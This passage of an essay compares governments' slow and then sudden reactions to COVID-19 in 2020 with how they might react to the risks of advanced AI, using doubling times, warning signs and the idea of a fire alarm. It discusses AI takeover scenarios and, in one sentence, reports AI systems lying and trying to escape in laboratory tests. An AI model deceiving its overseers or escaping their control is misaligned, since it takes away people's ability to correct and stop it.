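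The second point is the strongest objection to the optimists' case. Most of the governments that acted early had been through SARS or MERS. If that experience explains their speed, governments won't have that advantage against a danger nobody has experienced.

The first point is weaker. Someone who had made an educational game about epidemics replied that people understood how one person infects another but were badly confused about exponential growth. A year into the pandemic, some policymakers had told the game's makers that it finally helped them understand. The same person thought that the right adviser could matter a great deal when politicians panic, even without an earlier experience like SARS. The British case partly supports this, since Cummings and the Warners helped change Johnson's course within days.

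He also thought AI might be easier in one way, because an AI that threatened governments might get their attention sooner. COVID-19 killed individuals and ruined businesses, but it didn't threaten states, and some governments even became more powerful.

### People who don't want to die

In 2020, Sammy Martin, a writer on existential risk, drew almost the opposite lesson to Soares's. He had fully grasped the danger on 27 February, partly thanks to "Seeing the Smoke", and expected a slow and incoherent response. The early response was indeed poor, but he hadn't expected governments and ordinary people to react as strongly as they did in March.

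He called this the Morituri Nolumus Mori effect, a phrase from one of Terry Pratchett's Discworld novels that means "we who are about to die don't want to". When danger is close, people respond more forcefully than pessimists expect, although they don't plan ahead and don't keep it up once the threat recedes. As evidence, Martin collected predictions that had already failed or come to look unlikely:

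- On 1 March, Wei Dai predicted that between 190 and 760 million people would eventually die. This assumed that half the world would catch the virus and that 5 to 20% of those people would die.
- On 19 March, the economist Robin Hanson warned against high hopes for governments that copied only a few surface features of China's policy. Within two months, New Zealand and Germany had suppressed their outbreaks by doing roughly that.
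- British government modellers expected London to run out of intensive care beds, but it didn't.
- British behavioural scientists doubted that people would obey a strict lockdown, and far more did than expected.

Some of these mistakes came from early data rather than from underestimating people's reactions. That data suggested that 10 to 20% of infected people would need hospital treatment, while a later estimate was 4.4%. The higher figures made overwhelmed hospitals look far deadlier. Martin acknowledged this, but pointed out that the hospitalization estimates couldn't explain wrong predictions about how many people would be infected or which measures governments would adopt.

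He also argued that people's caution worked like a thermostat. Suppose each infected person would infect three others in normal times, and people cut their contacts to a share f of the usual number. Then

R = 3f.

If f is above one third, cases grow, and people become frightened and cut their contacts further. If it is below one third, cases shrink and people relax. R therefore tends to hover around 1 even without a plan, as it did in the United States in the summer of 2020. A government that plans ahead can bring R lower, as the European lockdowns did when they reduced it to between 0.6 and 0.8.

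This fits the evidence from March well, but whether such a reaction is enough depends on the threat. If people cut their contacts by 60%, an R of 2 falls to 0.8, which ends the epidemic. The same cut lowers an R of 3 only to 1.2, and an R of 8 to 3.2, so the epidemic keeps growing. Martin thought the response of 2020 would have worked perfectly against a virus with an R of 1.5 to 2, and would have been clearly inadequate against one with an R of 8.

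According to Martin, the philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill had proposed something similar to explain why humanity had so far avoided the worst disasters. Ord was also concerned about the lack of preparation, which he blamed partly on people's habit of judging a danger by how easily they can remember an example. The two views are compatible, because people who struggle to imagine a danger in January may be unable to ignore it by March.

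Another writer had already given the name "sleepwalk bias" to the assumption that people will walk into a disaster more blindly than is plausible. He linked it to an idea he had found in the work of the social theorist Jon Elster, that we tend to think of other people as younger siblings, less able to reflect and plan than we are. He wrote that people can fail to react in time when a disaster comes too fast, when its signs are unclear or easy to overlook, when countries are in conflict or hope that others will bear the burden, or when the problem is harder than it first seemed. On 9 March 2020, an economist friend of his predicted that rich countries would take drastic measures and therefore have relatively few deaths. The friend was right about the measures but too optimistic about the deaths.

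Martin imagined AI following a similar course, in which warning signs increase a little every day, officials say there is nothing to worry about, and a few small disasters change nothing. Then everyone panics, and governments restrict AI either just before the crisis or just too late.

A reader of his essay pointed out the main weakness in this comparison. People who stayed at home in March 2020 protected themselves as well as others, but nobody can avoid an AI takeover by staying at home. Another reader objected that even a successful ban might last only a few years, because researchers would keep finding ways to do more with the computers they had.

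### Concern without an alarm

In her 2021 reply to Yudkowsky, Grace used COVID-19 as an example of a danger that drew a response without any single alarm. Concern rose and fell, people disagreed about how careful to be, and near-universal agreement may never have come. She found a similar pattern with the ozone layer. In 1976 the US National Academy of Sciences strongly supported the theory that certain gases were destroying it, and several countries then banned some uses of those gases. But scientists had studied the question only because a few people were already worried.

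The evening of 11 March 2020 came closer to a fire alarm than she allows, but her account explains the preceding weeks better.

Grace also doubts that embarrassment always makes people less careful. She felt awkward wearing a heavy-duty respirator when those around her had none, and a friend felt just as awkward without a mask among people who wore them. This suggests that people fear standing out, whether or not the group is cautious. Among people who worry about AI for a living, embarrassment may therefore push towards alarm, so readers can't assume that their warnings are understated.

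She thinks real fire alarms often work through authority. People leave a university building because somebody orders them to. The official who wrote the rule did so long before any fire, when writing it didn't look like a sign of fear. H-E-B's pandemic plan worked in much the same way. Governments and companies could decide in advance what they will do when an AI system fails a particular safety test, without waiting for an event that convinces everybody.

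In September 2026, a resignation came close to testing whether AI researchers were waiting for social permission to speak. Jacob Coxon had left the AI company Anthropic and warned that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. *Ex-Anthropic Employee Warns AI 'Could Kill Us All'* (Welch, 2026) reports that several current staff members then publicly agreed. They presumably already knew most of what Coxon knew, so his statement gave them little new evidence but may well have made it easier to speak. But some may have said the same thing before, when fewer reporters were listening.

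A week later, Perrigo's *The AI Tipping Point* (2026) described growing alarm in the industry and a struggle to turn warnings into action. If people say openly that they are afraid and still can't get much done, they need something other than permission. In *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims that AI could kill us all*, Forlini (2026) complains that Coxon never explains what people are supposed to do. Falkovich could tell his readers to buy food and soap, but someone who fears an AI takeover has no equivalent precaution to take.

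### The virus and AI compared

| | COVID-19 in early 2020 | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling time | About five days for early cases outside China | About seven months for the length of task AI can complete, according to Weeks |
| Visible victims | Patients dying in Wuhan and then in Italy | None from an AI takeover; some from lesser harms |
| Past examples | SARS, MERS, the influenza of 1918 | No close example |
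| Who profits from carrying on | Businesses that would lose customers, but nobody gained from the virus itself | AI companies, their investors and their users |
| Whether a late, strong reaction can work | Yes, at the cost of many lives | Only while people can still stop the systems |

The difference in doubling times favours the optimists. A three-week delay in February 2020 allowed infections to grow about 18-fold. At the pace Weeks gives, AI would take almost two and a half years to double as many times, which is long enough for parliaments to pass laws. Todd reports, however, that progress has been faster since 2024.

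But some experts think there is very little of that time left. According to *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the AI researcher Paul Christiano said in November 2026 that AI systems could take over within six to 12 months, and called for a pause. At seven months per doubling, that is one or two doublings, equivalent to about four to nine days of the early epidemic. Many people are sceptical of such short forecasts. If Christiano is right, however, the slower growth would help governments little, because it doesn't let them negotiate a treaty much faster.

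The number of victims matters even more when people react late. A virus that has infected ten times as many people kills roughly ten times as many, so frightened people had a rough guide to how careful to be. Soares and Yudkowsky argue in *Will there be warning shots?* that AI gives no such guide, because a system a tenth of the way to superintelligence doesn't destroy a tenth of the planet. They also say that the world has reacted with indifference to reports of AI systems lying and trying to escape in laboratory tests. Anyone who relies on Martin's effect has to show that AI will do visible and frightening harm while people can still switch it off. People who worry mainly about jobs have an easier case to make, since unemployment rises gradually and governments publish the figures.

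The pessimists have to show that governments failed in 2020 for reasons that also apply to AI. Some reasons do seem to apply, such as a weak understanding of exponential growth and a tendency to wait for proof. Others may not. British officials followed a plan written for a different disease. American officials had little information in February because their tests didn't work, whereas the companies building AI can test it every day.

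Those who blame inaction on a lack of social permission need evidence that people were privately worried. The fund managers surveyed in February 2020 were as calm in private as in public, which counted against that explanation. AI researchers have been fairly open about their concerns. In 2021, Grace could already cite a survey in which the median researcher gave a 5% chance of an outcome as bad as the destruction of the world. If legislators know that figure and do little, they may be ignoring a modest probability, as Scott Alexander thought journalists did in 2020, rather than waiting for someone else to admit fear.

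The optimists' argument also assumes that a precaution benefits whoever takes it first. A county that closed its bars in March 2020 protected some of its own residents even if the next county's bars stayed open. But a country that stops its companies from developing AI gives up their revenue and may still face a dangerous system built abroad. The Bay Area's health officers reduced a milder version of this problem by signing their order together, but there were only seven of them, they trusted each other, and they needed only a few days to agree.
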